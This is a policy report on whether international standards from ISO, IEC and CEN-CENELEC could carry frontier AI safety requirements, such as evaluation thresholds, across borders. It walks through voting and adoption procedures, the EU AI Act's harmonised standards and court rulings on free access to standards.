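# Can international standards carry frontier AI safety requirements across borders?

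## What international standards are and what frontier AI safety requirements contain

An international standard is a document in which experts from many countries set out common rules for a product, a process or the running of an organisation. Makers of shipping containers follow such standards, so a container loaded in Shanghai fits a crane in Rotterdam. Standards are not binding on their own, but they have carried technical requirements across borders in many fields because national bodies republish them, lawmakers refer to them and trade rules favour them.

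It is an open question whether international standards could carry safety requirements for frontier AI across borders. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Developers sell these models worldwide, mostly over the internet, but the rules on them are national or regional. The European Union has its AI Act, other governments have written or are writing their own rules, and several developers have published voluntary safety policies. A developer can therefore face several versions of roughly the same duty, while a country with no rules gets whatever safeguards the developer built for other markets or added voluntarily. One standard that every country adopted could remedy both problems, but it is unclear what the standard would contain. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise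 the frontier of AI?* and describe significant ambiguity about which aspects of advanced AI to standardise, when to do it, and who should do it.

### Standards, regulations and tests

A standard for electrical plugs is a document that specifies the length of the pins, the distance between them and the heat the casing must withstand. If a government forbids the sale of appliances whose plugs do not meet these specifications, its rule is a technical regulation. When a laboratory measures the pins, heats the casing and issues a certificate, it is doing conformity assessment.

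Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), a standard is a document from a recognised body that provides rules or characteristics for common and repeated use, and compliance with it is voluntary. A technical regulation sets out product characteristics, or the related processes and production methods, and compliance is mandatory. Conformity assessment covers any procedure for checking whether a product meets either kind of document, from sampling and inspection to accreditation. ISO and IEC, the two largest standards organisations, define "standard" more broadly, to include documents that are mandatory or that cover services. The TBT Agreement excludes services, which will matter because most customers use a frontier model as an online service. The voluntary sense of "standard" is more useful here because it separates the text that experts write from the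 legal force that a government may add to it.

Plugs also show that a finished international standard may not be widely adopted. Only a few countries, including South Africa and Paraguay, have adopted standards based on the international design, IEC 60906-1, according to *Safety of world plugs and sockets*, a page from Estonia's standards body, EVS. According to the page, this is because other sockets were already installed, and replacing them costs more than the adapters travellers still carry.

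Getting companies to follow a standard is harder for AI safety than for plugs. A plug manufacturer has its own reasons to follow the local standard, since plugs that don't fit the sockets won't sell, but an AI developer that skips a safety test still has a working product. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that make products work together from standards that limit harm to other people, and argue that companies typically need pressure from regulation, reputation or customers to adopt the second kind. Their interviewees reported low take-up of international AI standards so far, though some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI.

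### Who writes them

Three organisations write most of the standards that governments treat as international. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, covers telecommunications. According to a count by the consultancy Mesopartner that is now several years old, the ITU had 193 member states, ISO had 165 members and the IEC had 88. Only 124 of ISO's members were full members, and a country's class of membership determines how far it can take part in committees and what rights it has to adopt the resulting standards.

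The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in the United Kingdom and SAC in China. Each body has mirror committees, domestic groups of companies, academics, officials and others that follow the work of one international committee and decide the national position. ISO expects the mirror committees to coordinate so that each country casts a single, consolidated vote. In committees that ISO and the IEC run jointly, including the one for AI, each country has one vote regardless of how many experts it sends.

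A national body chooses its status separately for each committee. Participating members (P-members) must vote and contribute to meetings. Observing members (O-members) receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a required vote and gives no satisfactory answer to a reminder becomes an O-member. Working groups write the drafts, and their national experts serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries.

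CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, and their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. The European Commission can ask them to write a harmonised standard to support a particular EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

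### From proposal to publication

The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the first single rulebook for both organisations, sets out the procedure for developing standards (ISO/IEC, 2026). It took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). An idea goes through six stages to become a published standard, and a committee can use an optional preliminary stage to study a subject that is not yet ready to be standardised.

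| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, a committee or another entitled organisation proposes a project, ideally with a first draft | Two-thirds of the P-members voting say yes, and at least four or five of those (depending on the committee's size) commit experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | Consensus in the working group |
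| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft, and the committee responds to every comment | Consensus among the P-members, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote, with technical comments | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final draft, with no further technical changes | The same two tests |
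| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. A project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months lapses, unless the committee gets one extension of up to a year.

In the ISO/IEC rules, "consensus" means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take every view into account and reconcile conflicts. It need not mean unanimity. Opposition counts as sustained only if those who hold it state it at minuted meetings and maintain it. The committee's leadership, in practice the chair working with the committee manager, decides whose interests are concerned, whether the opposition comes from an important part of them, and whether consensus exists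 despite it. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but they need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. If the chair doubts that consensus exists, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough to send the draft forward.

Formal ballots are instead decided by counting votes under two tests, and countries that took no part in the drafting can make a draft pass or fail. Suppose 40 P-members vote on an enquiry draft, 28 for and 12 against. The 70% support exceeds the required two-thirds, but if nobody else votes, the draft fails because 30% of all votes are negative. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 12 out of 50, or 24%, and the draft passes.

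Abstentions don't count in either test, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical comments. This rule makes sense for a plug standard, but it suits an AI safety threshold less well. A country might object that the threshold tolerates too much risk, or too little, which is only partly a technical complaint. Its vote would not count unless it put the objection in technical terms.

No single government can block an international standard under these rules, however many frontier developers it has at home. But a government that loses the vote can still decline to adopt the standard. Members of ISO and the IEC have the right to republish an international standard as a national one, and many don't, as the plug example shows.

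### The two committees for AI

SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its chair and committee manager come from the United States, and its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), listed working-group convenors from Canada, Ireland, Japan and China. By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing countries, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2025).

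The published work covers topics such as terminology, management systems, impact assessment, data quality, bias and explainability. Newer projects cover AI incident reporting, the testing of AI systems (in a series), and the risks of generative AI. These are closer to frontier safety, but no title on the list of new work refers to dangerous capabilities. The same plan has a roadmap that includes a "potential AGI related topic" from one working group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The group put this topic five or more years ahead, which is very late given the present pace of AI development.

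SC 42's European counterpart is JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee whose standards include those for the AI Act. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, which shows 24 published standards, reproduces the committee's remit. JTC 21 is to produce AI standards that primarily underpin EU legislation, policies and values, and to consider adopting international standards, including SC 42's. The two committees cooperate under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, so international AI standards already have a route into European law. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but that in other areas the international standards turned out to be inadequate for the AI Act.

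### What a frontier safety requirement looks like

Many of the requirements that a standard might include come from developers' frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, each developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Another source is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

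Some frontier AI safety requirements resemble ordinary management rules. A company might commit to naming a responsible executive, keeping records of its tests or reporting serious incidents. The distinctive requirement is the evaluation threshold, a test result or capability level that triggers a stated safety duty, such as stronger safeguards or a halt.

In a hypothetical example, a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It gives two groups of people with basic training in biology the same planning task, using a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one. One group may use the model, and the other has only a search engine. Specialists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the average score of the group with the model is more than 1.5 times that of the other group, the developer may not release the model until it has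 added filters that reliably block this kind of help and secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft.

The example has a harm, a test, a line and a duty. Set it beside the plug. Two competent laboratories that measure the same pin will get the same length. Two competent teams that run this test could easily disagree about the same model, because the score depends on whom they recruit, how long the volunteers have, how much coaching they get in using the model, and how the graders mark a plan that is half right. A standard would need to settle all of that before the figure of one and a half meant anything, and it would still have to say what "reliably" requires of a filter. (Thresholds come in several kinds, and not all of them lean so heavily on human volunteers.)

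Roberts and Ziosi argue that, because of difficulties like this, traditional standards bodies should write higher-level standards on well-established problems and leave detailed testing methods to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and the government institutes that evaluate AI models. They studied bias in large language models, which is an older and more thoroughly researched problem than dangerous capabilities, and more entangled with local discrimination law. Their lessons about slow procedure probably apply to frontier safety too, but those about conflicting values may apply less well, because governments that disagree about fairness can still agree that a model should not help anyone build a weapon.

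### The argument for standardisation

Put together, the case for using international standards to carry frontier safety requirements rests on six premises.

1. The content can be written as a standard. Someone has to be able to state the requirement precisely enough that strangers in another country would apply it in the same way.
2. Countries would adopt it intact. The strongest form is identical adoption, in which a national body publishes the international text with no change in technical content. Local law can get in the way: one of the people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a standard built on the American "four-fifths rule", a rough check for discrimination in selection, would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom.
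3. Law would give it force. A legislature can refer to the standard, as the EU does through harmonised standards. Trade law adds some pressure, because WTO members must, with exceptions, use a relevant international standard as a basis for their technical regulations.
4. Test results would be accepted abroad. Governments can arrange this through mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts test results or approvals that another has issued. Frontier models make it harder because developers keep changing them, and a certificate may describe a model that no longer exists in quite that form.
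5. A suitable body could write it in time. The interviewees put ISO's development times at 18 to 36 months.
6. Industry influence would not distort it. Large technology companies can afford full-time standards staff, and few other participants can.

If all six hold, experts would write a safety requirement once, it would bind developers in every country that adopts it, and one round of testing would show whether a model meets it.

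Some of the premises matter more than others. If the first fails, there is nothing to carry across borders. If only the fourth fails, the requirement still crosses borders, but the developer has to repeat its tests in each country, which is wasteful but perhaps tolerable. A failure of the sixth would be the hardest to detect, because a standard that companies have weakened can cross borders as easily as a strong one, or more easily.

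The premises can also conflict. A committee that hurries to satisfy the fifth premise has less time to win over the countries whose adoption the second depends on. Wider participation is the usual remedy for industry influence, but some interviewees complained that it had slowed the work because newcomers reopened questions the group had almost settled. Even if each premise is plausible by itself, they all have to hold for the same document at the same time. The following sections test them one by one, starting with adoption.

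## Identical national adoption of an international standard

Once a national standards body adopts an international standard, local companies, regulators and buyers find it in the same catalogue as every other national standard, under a number issued by a body they already know.

The rules for copying an international standard are in ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), usually called Guide 21-1. ISO/IEC confirmed it in October 2023, so it still applies.

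### Identical, modified and not equivalent

Guide 21-1 distinguishes three degrees of correspondence between a national standard and an international one. The table's last column applies them to the previous section's hypothetical biological-weapons test, which has a threshold of 1.5 times the control group's score.

| Degree | What the national body may change | The hypothetical threshold |
|---|---|---|
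| Identical (IDT) | Language, misprints, the title, local synonyms ("elevators" for "lifts"), decimal commas or points, and added advice that contains no requirements | "1,5" becomes "1.5", and an annex suggests a form for the test report |
| Modified (MOD) | Technical content, if the body identifies and explains each change and readers can still compare the two texts easily | The figure becomes 2, and a note explains why |
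| Not equivalent (NEQ) | Anything, with no clear list of changes | The body rewrites the test and the figure without listing the differences |

A standard in the bottom row does not count as an adoption.

An identical standard satisfies what ISO/IEC call the vice versa principle: whatever complies with the international text complies with the national one, and the reverse. If Japan and Brazil both adopt a standard identically, a model that meets the Japanese version meets the Brazilian one as well. (Whether Brazil would accept the Japanese test report is another matter.)

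A national body that adopts a standard as "modified" may drop some of the original's options, add tests, tighten or relax a requirement, or offer an alternative of equal status. The label is the same whether a country doubles the threshold or halves it, so a foreign developer has to read the list of deviations to find out which. Small changes can also add up, which is the main reason ISO/IEC give for preferring identical adoption, even where two national bodies both think their changes are insignificant. Suppose one country gives the volunteers two days instead of the original five, and another tells its graders to give no marks for a plan that is half right. Each country has made only one change, but a model could pass in either one and fail in the other.

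Standards often take their definitions or test methods from other standards. If a national body replaces one of those with a national document that is not identical, its version of the first standard also becomes "modified", even if the rest of the text stays the same. An AI testing standard would probably rely on other documents for its vocabulary, statistics and security requirements, and a country would have to adopt all of them unchanged for the threshold to mean the same thing there.

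Copying an international standard takes little work. A national standards body can reprint or translate the text, or issue an endorsement notice, which is a short announcement that the international text now has the status of a national standard. ISO and IEC advise against redrafting because new wording can hide a technical change. They also want the national number to show how the standard relates to the international one. An identical standard may carry the international number after the national letters, but a modified one may carry only a national number.

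Timing is a weaker point of identical adoption, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. A body that adopts a standard must include every amendment that exists on that day, but it is only advised to adopt later amendments as soon as possible. If ISO and IEC lowered a threshold after a new kind of model appeared, some countries would have the new figure within weeks and others would keep the old one, even though every copy started out identical.

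ISO and IEC accept that full adoption of an international standard is sometimes impracticable, and their list of acceptable reasons includes national security and the protection of human health or safety. These concerns are exceptional for most products but are almost the whole purpose of a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so a government that disliked the international threshold would have an accepted reason to change it.

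### The duty to adopt in Europe

Members of ISO and the IEC may adopt a standard identically, change it or ignore it. The *IEC–CENELEC Agreement on Common Planning of New Work and Parallel Voting* (2016), between the IEC and its European counterpart, describes an IEC standard as a "recommendation", with no obligation to implement it.

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), each member of CEN and CENELEC must publish every European Standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The deadline for both is normally six months after the text becomes available, according to CEN's *Date of withdrawal*.

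A member that voted against the standard usually has the same duty. CEN approves a standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. The standard then binds all 34 members, including the British, Swiss and Turkish bodies, whose countries are outside the EU. If the standard fails this count, CEN counts only the votes of the 29 members from the European Economic Area, which are those of the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. A standard that passes only the second count binds those 29 and any other member that voted for it. The same fallback applies to standards that the European Commission has requested, such as those for the AI Act, so the five members from outside the area cannot block them.

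The duty begins well before publication. Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a project, its members accept a "standstill" and may not publish a new or revised national standard on the subject that could undermine the common one. After approval, a national standard may not add requirements within the European standard's scope.

Suppose Germany's standards body thought the European threshold for biological risk was too lenient. It could not publish a stricter German standard on the same test. It could ask the technical board for an exemption, and the board would have to decide within five months. If the safety problem were urgent, it could propose a Europe-wide amendment, and CEN and CENELEC would have four months to complete the procedure. These rules would not stop the German parliament from acting, because they bind only standards bodies, and only within those bodies' legal powers. The standstill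 keeps the texts uniform, but it also stops national bodies from trying tougher tests in their own standards while the European project is under way, which could take years for a contested AI standard.

CEN and CENELEC publish Technical Specifications for subjects that are still developing. Members must make these documents available but, unlike with European Standards, do not have to adopt them identically or withdraw conflicting national standards. Early documents on testing frontier models might well take this form, since the methods are unsettled. The strongest adoption rule in international standardisation would then not apply to them.

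### Parallel votes

Europe's duty would be of limited use outside Europe if European and international committees wrote different texts. Two agreements reduce that risk. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links CEN with ISO. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links CENELEC with the IEC and replaced earlier versions signed in Lugano and Dresden.

Under the Vienna Agreement, either ISO or CEN leads a joint project, and the leader's rules apply. The ISO committee usually leads, and the European committee may send up to four observers, according to *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. ISO and CEN then hold the public enquiry and the final vote on the same draft at the same time. They publish identical standards if both votes succeed, and consult each other if one fails. CEN-CENELEC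 state that Europe prefers ISO on the condition that the international standard meets European legal and market requirements and that major players outside Europe implement it too.

The Frankfurt Agreement goes further towards making the international text the default. CENELEC offers most of its new projects to the IEC before doing them itself, and IEC drafts automatically go to a European vote, apart from listed exceptions. If the IEC falls behind the agreed timetable, CENELEC may finish the work alone.

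A national body therefore votes twice on one draft, and it can reasonably vote differently each time. At the IEC it decides whether the text makes a good recommendation, whereas at CENELEC it accepts a duty to publish the text and withdraw its own. If the IEC approves a draft and CENELEC rejects it, the IEC publishes anyway. CENELEC can then leave the standard out of the European collection or write changes to it, as CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)* explains. If CENELEC approves a draft that the IEC rejects, CENELEC can turn it into a European Standard.

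As a result, about half of European Standards (11,432 of 22,809) were identical to ISO or IEC standards at the end of 2025, by CEN-CENELEC's own count. The share was higher among those published that year, at 843 of 1,433. CENELEC, which covers electrical standards, classes 83% of its 2025 publications as identical to IEC standards. Non-member countries also adopt European standards, though they have no duty to do so. CEN-CENELEC recorded 9,543 new adoptions by these countries in 2025.

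These figures show that countries will accept a common text on a very wide range of subjects, but not whether they would accept one where governments disagree about how much risk to tolerate. The figures count only texts that passed a vote, and texts on such subjects may never pass.

### The AI terminology standard in Europe

ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology, has been through this process. ISO and IEC published it in 2022. The European version, EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, falls under the rules on national publication and withdrawal because it is a European Standard.

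SC 42 has since drafted an amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). The draft defines terms such as "large language model", "foundation model" and "prompt". It also describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations, and "safety alignment" as the part of that effort that puts safeguards in the system and its use. Voting on the draft ran from 25 August to 17 November 2025, and its cover is marked "ISO/CEN parallel processing".

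Slovenia's standards body circulated the same draft under the number SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025. The number shows the draft's route, with SIST as the Slovenian prefix, EN as the European prefix, and the rest from ISO and IEC. The Slovenian cover states that the document is identical to the European draft. The title appears in Slovenian, English, German and French, and the pages after the cover are the English ISO/IEC draft.

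Identical adoption works as intended here, since Slovenia can add an international committee's definition to its catalogue word for word, without redrafting it. But the process is slow, and the catalogue entry gives 17 March 2027 as the amendment's publication date, more than four years after ChatGPT made large language models widely known.

A vocabulary is also the easiest kind of AI standard to copy. A company that disagrees with the definition of "prompt" loses nothing when its country adopts it. The affected developers and governments would pay far more attention to a threshold that could keep a product off the market, both in the committee and at each national body. Europe has already found it harder to adopt standards with more at stake. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard for the AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, for reasons covered in the next section.

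### Where the copies differ

In electrical safety, countries have for decades adopted international standards in nearly identical form. Where an IEC standard does not meet European needs, including the requirements of EU law, CENELEC can write "common modifications", which apply across its membership. According to CENELEC's *Common modifications to IEC (draft) standards*, these can add to, alter or delete parts of the IEC text. CENELEC says they normally include stronger health and safety guarantees.

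In a catalogue, it is easy to confuse an identical European version of an IEC standard with an amended one. KAN's *European amendments to IEC standards* explains that an identical version is numbered EN IEC 6xxxx, while an amended one is numbered EN 6xxxx, with the same digits. A manufacturer that tests a product against the IEC original may have to meet further requirements before the product complies with the amended version.

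Individual countries can also depart from a European Standard in two ways. A special national condition covers lasting local circumstances, and the committee adds it to the standard if it accepts the request. An A-deviation reflects a national law that conflicts with the standard. The member must cite the exact legal requirement and the reasons for it, normally before the public enquiry ends, and CEN-CENELEC's technical board monitors how members use these deviations. Members must also do everything they can to change a rule that stops them from implementing a standard, although most standards bodies have little power over legislation.

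Something similar would probably happen to an AI standard. A-deviations exist for legal conflicts like the one over the four-fifths rule in the United Kingdom, and dangerous-capability tests may run into others, for example over who may handle sensitive biological information or how a developer may recruit volunteers. Such deviations are tolerable if they are few and visible. ISO/IEC argues for listing them openly because people then keep asking whether they are still necessary, whereas hidden deviations can remain after the reason for them has gone.

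Whether national changes strengthen or weaken a standard matters more than how many there are. European deviations from international electrical standards tend to make products safer, because EU law sets minimum requirements that the modified standard has to meet. A country with no law on frontier AI has no such minimum, so its standards body could weaken a threshold and still properly record the adoption as "modified", provided it explained the change.

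### Counting standards and changing conduct

Sixteen of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reach one of the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, which is among the highest totals for any of the report's 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the report in November. The countries assessed include the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, France, Brazil and Ethiopia.

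To reach the second tier, a country needs a current national AI standard and participating membership of SC 42. It also needs a certification or testing scheme, recent work on AI standards, or a public plan for them. The national standard can be an identical adoption of an international one, so a country could qualify just by republishing one SC 42 document, joining the committee and posting a work plan. The standard need not deal with frontier models or dangerous capabilities, and no company has to follow it.

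Far fewer countries do well on indicators closer to what developers do. Six of the 24 reach the top two tiers for reporting AI incidents, and about a fifth do so for controlling risks at deployment. The comparison is a little unfair, because the deployment indicator requires evidence that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system, and a country may have had no occasion to do so. The report also relies on public information up to the end of August 2026 and covers countries chosen partly because such information was available. Still, a country can do well on standards before it has any means of restraining a developer, and the report does not treat the adoption of a rule as evidence of its implementation.

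Companies can leave a similar gap between paper and practice. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the same family as ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. These standards describe how an organisation should set objectives, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct its mistakes. They don't specify how good its products must be or how much it may pollute. An auditor can properly certify a company that has its procedures in order but has set itself modest objectives. A frontier developer could likewise have an orderly process for deciding on releases and still release a model that other experts consider too dangerous. An evaluation threshold would close part of this gap by specifying a result, but only for companies required to meet it.

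National adoption does not oblige companies to meet a standard. ISO/IEC state that Guide 21-1 contains no rules for using a standard in production, trade or legislation. Even the strict European duty falls on standards bodies, which must publish one text and withdraw another. A company in Ljubljana may ignore the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 22989, just as it could ignore the original, unless a contract or law requires it to use the standard.

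## How laws give a voluntary standard force

Lawmakers can make a standard compulsory. The EU, for example, requires cigarette manufacturers to measure certain emissions with methods from ISO standards. But EU product law usually leaves standards voluntary and rewards companies for following them. California's law on frontier AI only requires large developers to explain how they use standards. The AI Act relies on the EU's system of rewards, so its record so far is the best available evidence of how a law might give force to a frontier safety standard.

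### From legal duty to test method

EU law requires that toys for small children have no parts the children could swallow or inhale. It leaves the test to a harmonised standard, under which a toy fails if a loose part fits inside a small cylinder of specified size. Politicians choose the result, which EU law calls an essential requirement, and technical experts decide how to measure it.

For AI, the process has six steps, most of which the European Commission describes in its published answers on AI Act standards.

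1. The European Parliament and the Council write essential requirements into a law. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment or credit assessment, the AI Act requires risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and more.
2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. They may refuse it.
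3. A committee drafts the standards, which for AI means JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings and point out problems early, but they don't take part in the drafting.
4. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish each standard, and their members republish it. Following it brings no presumption of conformity yet.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law. An annex shows which clause answers which legal requirement.
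6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities. Suppose the Commission had cited a standard containing the hypothetical biological-weapons test, with its threshold of 1.5 times the control group's score. If a model scored 1.3, the authorities would have to treat it as meeting the legal duty the test covered, and a regulator who still thought the model dangerous would have to prove that it was. If another model scored 1.7 and its developer skipped the extra safeguards, the developer could still try to show that it complied with the law, but it would bear the burden of proof.

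The thresholds in a cited standard are therefore easy to enforce, but hard to challenge if they are bad. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict the citation, but the presumption of conformity stands in the meantime. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a company gets the presumption only for the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a developer that followed a standard on biological risk would get no benefit from it in a dispute about cyberattacks.

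### The Commission's fallback

If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* explains that the Commission adopts them as implementing acts, a form of EU legislation. As adopted in 2024, Article 41 of the AI Act allows them only if CEN and CENELEC have refused the Commission's request for a standard, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, and no citation is expected within a reasonable time. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity. Otherwise, it must show that its own solution is at least as good.

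In their response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) argued that the Commission should use this power only in exceptional cases, because common specifications could undermine a market-driven system that companies already know. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the National Board of Trade Sweden, a government agency with less at stake, reached a similar view. Its *Common Specifications* recommends keeping harmonised standards as the main instrument and adding clearer safeguards on transparency and inclusiveness for when the Commission drafts its own rules.

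Common specifications also make it harder for a requirement to cross borders. When CEN and ISO develop a standard together, a Japanese or Brazilian standards body can vote on it and then publish it at home. A common specification is EU legislation, so those countries have no vote on it and no established way to adopt it, although they can copy the content. This fallback could quickly give a frontier safety rule legal force in Europe, but it would remove the main route by which other countries might adopt the rule.

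### Free access to standards

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards have legal effects and are "part of the law of the Union", as johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political* recounts. The Court could therefore interpret them. Until then, people had treated them as self-regulation outside the courts' reach. In the case, an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, was suing its supplier over crushed rock that had damaged a building, and the dispute turned partly on a European Standard for such material.

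Anyone should be able to read the law, but standards bodies sell their documents, even when those standards have legal force. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on legal certainty, openness and the rule of law.

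The Court did not abolish copyright in harmonised standards, although its Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had proposed excluding them from copyright in general. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's position in a statement in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). Verfassungsblog noted that the judgment left it unclear whether the EU must print the full text of standards in the Official Journal or only provide copies on request. *Is it really all about the money*, an academic comment on the judgment, predicts profound consequences for the European standards organisations, which rely on sales to fund their work.

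ISO and the IEC had even more reason to object, since about half of European Standards are identical to theirs, so free access to the European version also gives the public the international one. In December 2024 they sued the Commission in the General Court. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argued that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing their documents. They also argued that it had failed to consider whether the public interest in disclosure extended to international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, or whether disclosure would harm international relations.

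The Court of Justice, which ranks above the General Court, has since weakened the distinction between international and harmonised standards. Its judgment of 21 April 2026, in Case C-155/24, concerned a Dutch foundation against youth smoking that wanted the authorities to check filter cigarettes against the EU's emission limits, which depend on ISO measurement methods. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, the Court held that where an EU directive refers to international standards in this way, the people affected must have free access to them. The EU must pay for that access, particularly where the standards are under copyright. The ISO methods still apply even though the EU never published them in the Official Journal.

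EU lawmakers can therefore keep using ISO texts, but they can't make the public pay for them. CEN and CENELEC said the ruling was compatible with their existing arrangements for access and left copyright in place. Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO might have to open many of its standards to the public, at the EU's expense. IBF Solutions, which sells software for product compliance, had earlier suggested that free access could separate European from international standardisation. ISO and the IEC could become less willing to let CEN and CENELEC adopt their texts if every adoption costs them sales. That seems less likely if the EU pays a fair price, but it depends on terms the judgment did not set.

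Free access to standards causes a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. A full protocol for a biological-weapons test might include the questions, the marking scheme and an account of which steps amateurs usually get wrong. Developers could train their models on the questions, and someone with bad intentions could learn from the rest. A standard that the EU cited would probably have to describe how to build such a test and leave the sensitive material to a restricted document. That would make it harder for two countries to be sure they were running the same test.

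The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation in October 2026, partly in response to these cases. It would write the right of free access into law and create dedicated repositories for standards, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and the effect of access on the use of international standards in EU rules among the problems behind the reform. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

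### Why Europe is writing its own AI standards

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, known as M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

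In June 2025 it updated the request with an amendment, M/613.

SC 42 had already published standards on several of these subjects, but most did not fit the AI Act well enough. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why.

Their main objection is that the ISO/IEC texts tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could manage its own risks well, by limiting bad loans and bad publicity, and still wrongly reject thousands of the people the AI Act is meant to protect.

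The researchers also wanted standards that cover the product throughout its life as well as the organisation behind it. Documents that contain only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because nobody can check whether a company has met a recommendation. The existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

An international standard can come close to meeting a law's requirements and still fall short, as ISO/IEC 42001 did. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard instead. The Joint Research Centre thought that the new standard could still refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and that ISO's general documents on conformity assessment were a good basis for the European work.

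As a result, a company that wants both an internationally recognised certificate and a presumption of conformity in Europe has to deal with two management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for the certificate and a European standard for the presumption. Countries outside Europe may adopt the European standard, as they do with many other European standards, but they had no vote on it.

Even the new standards are unlikely to contain many numerical limits. The Joint Research Centre did not expect them to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted them to specify how a provider should choose a threshold, justify the choice and document the evidence. A frontier standard that took the same approach might let one developer choose 1.5 times the control group's score and another choose 3 times, if each could justify its figure. This would be much better than having no rule, but it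 would not give developers a common threshold.

### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the AI standards and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In 2024, the Joint Research Centre had already reported that participants often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover, before they could discuss the content.

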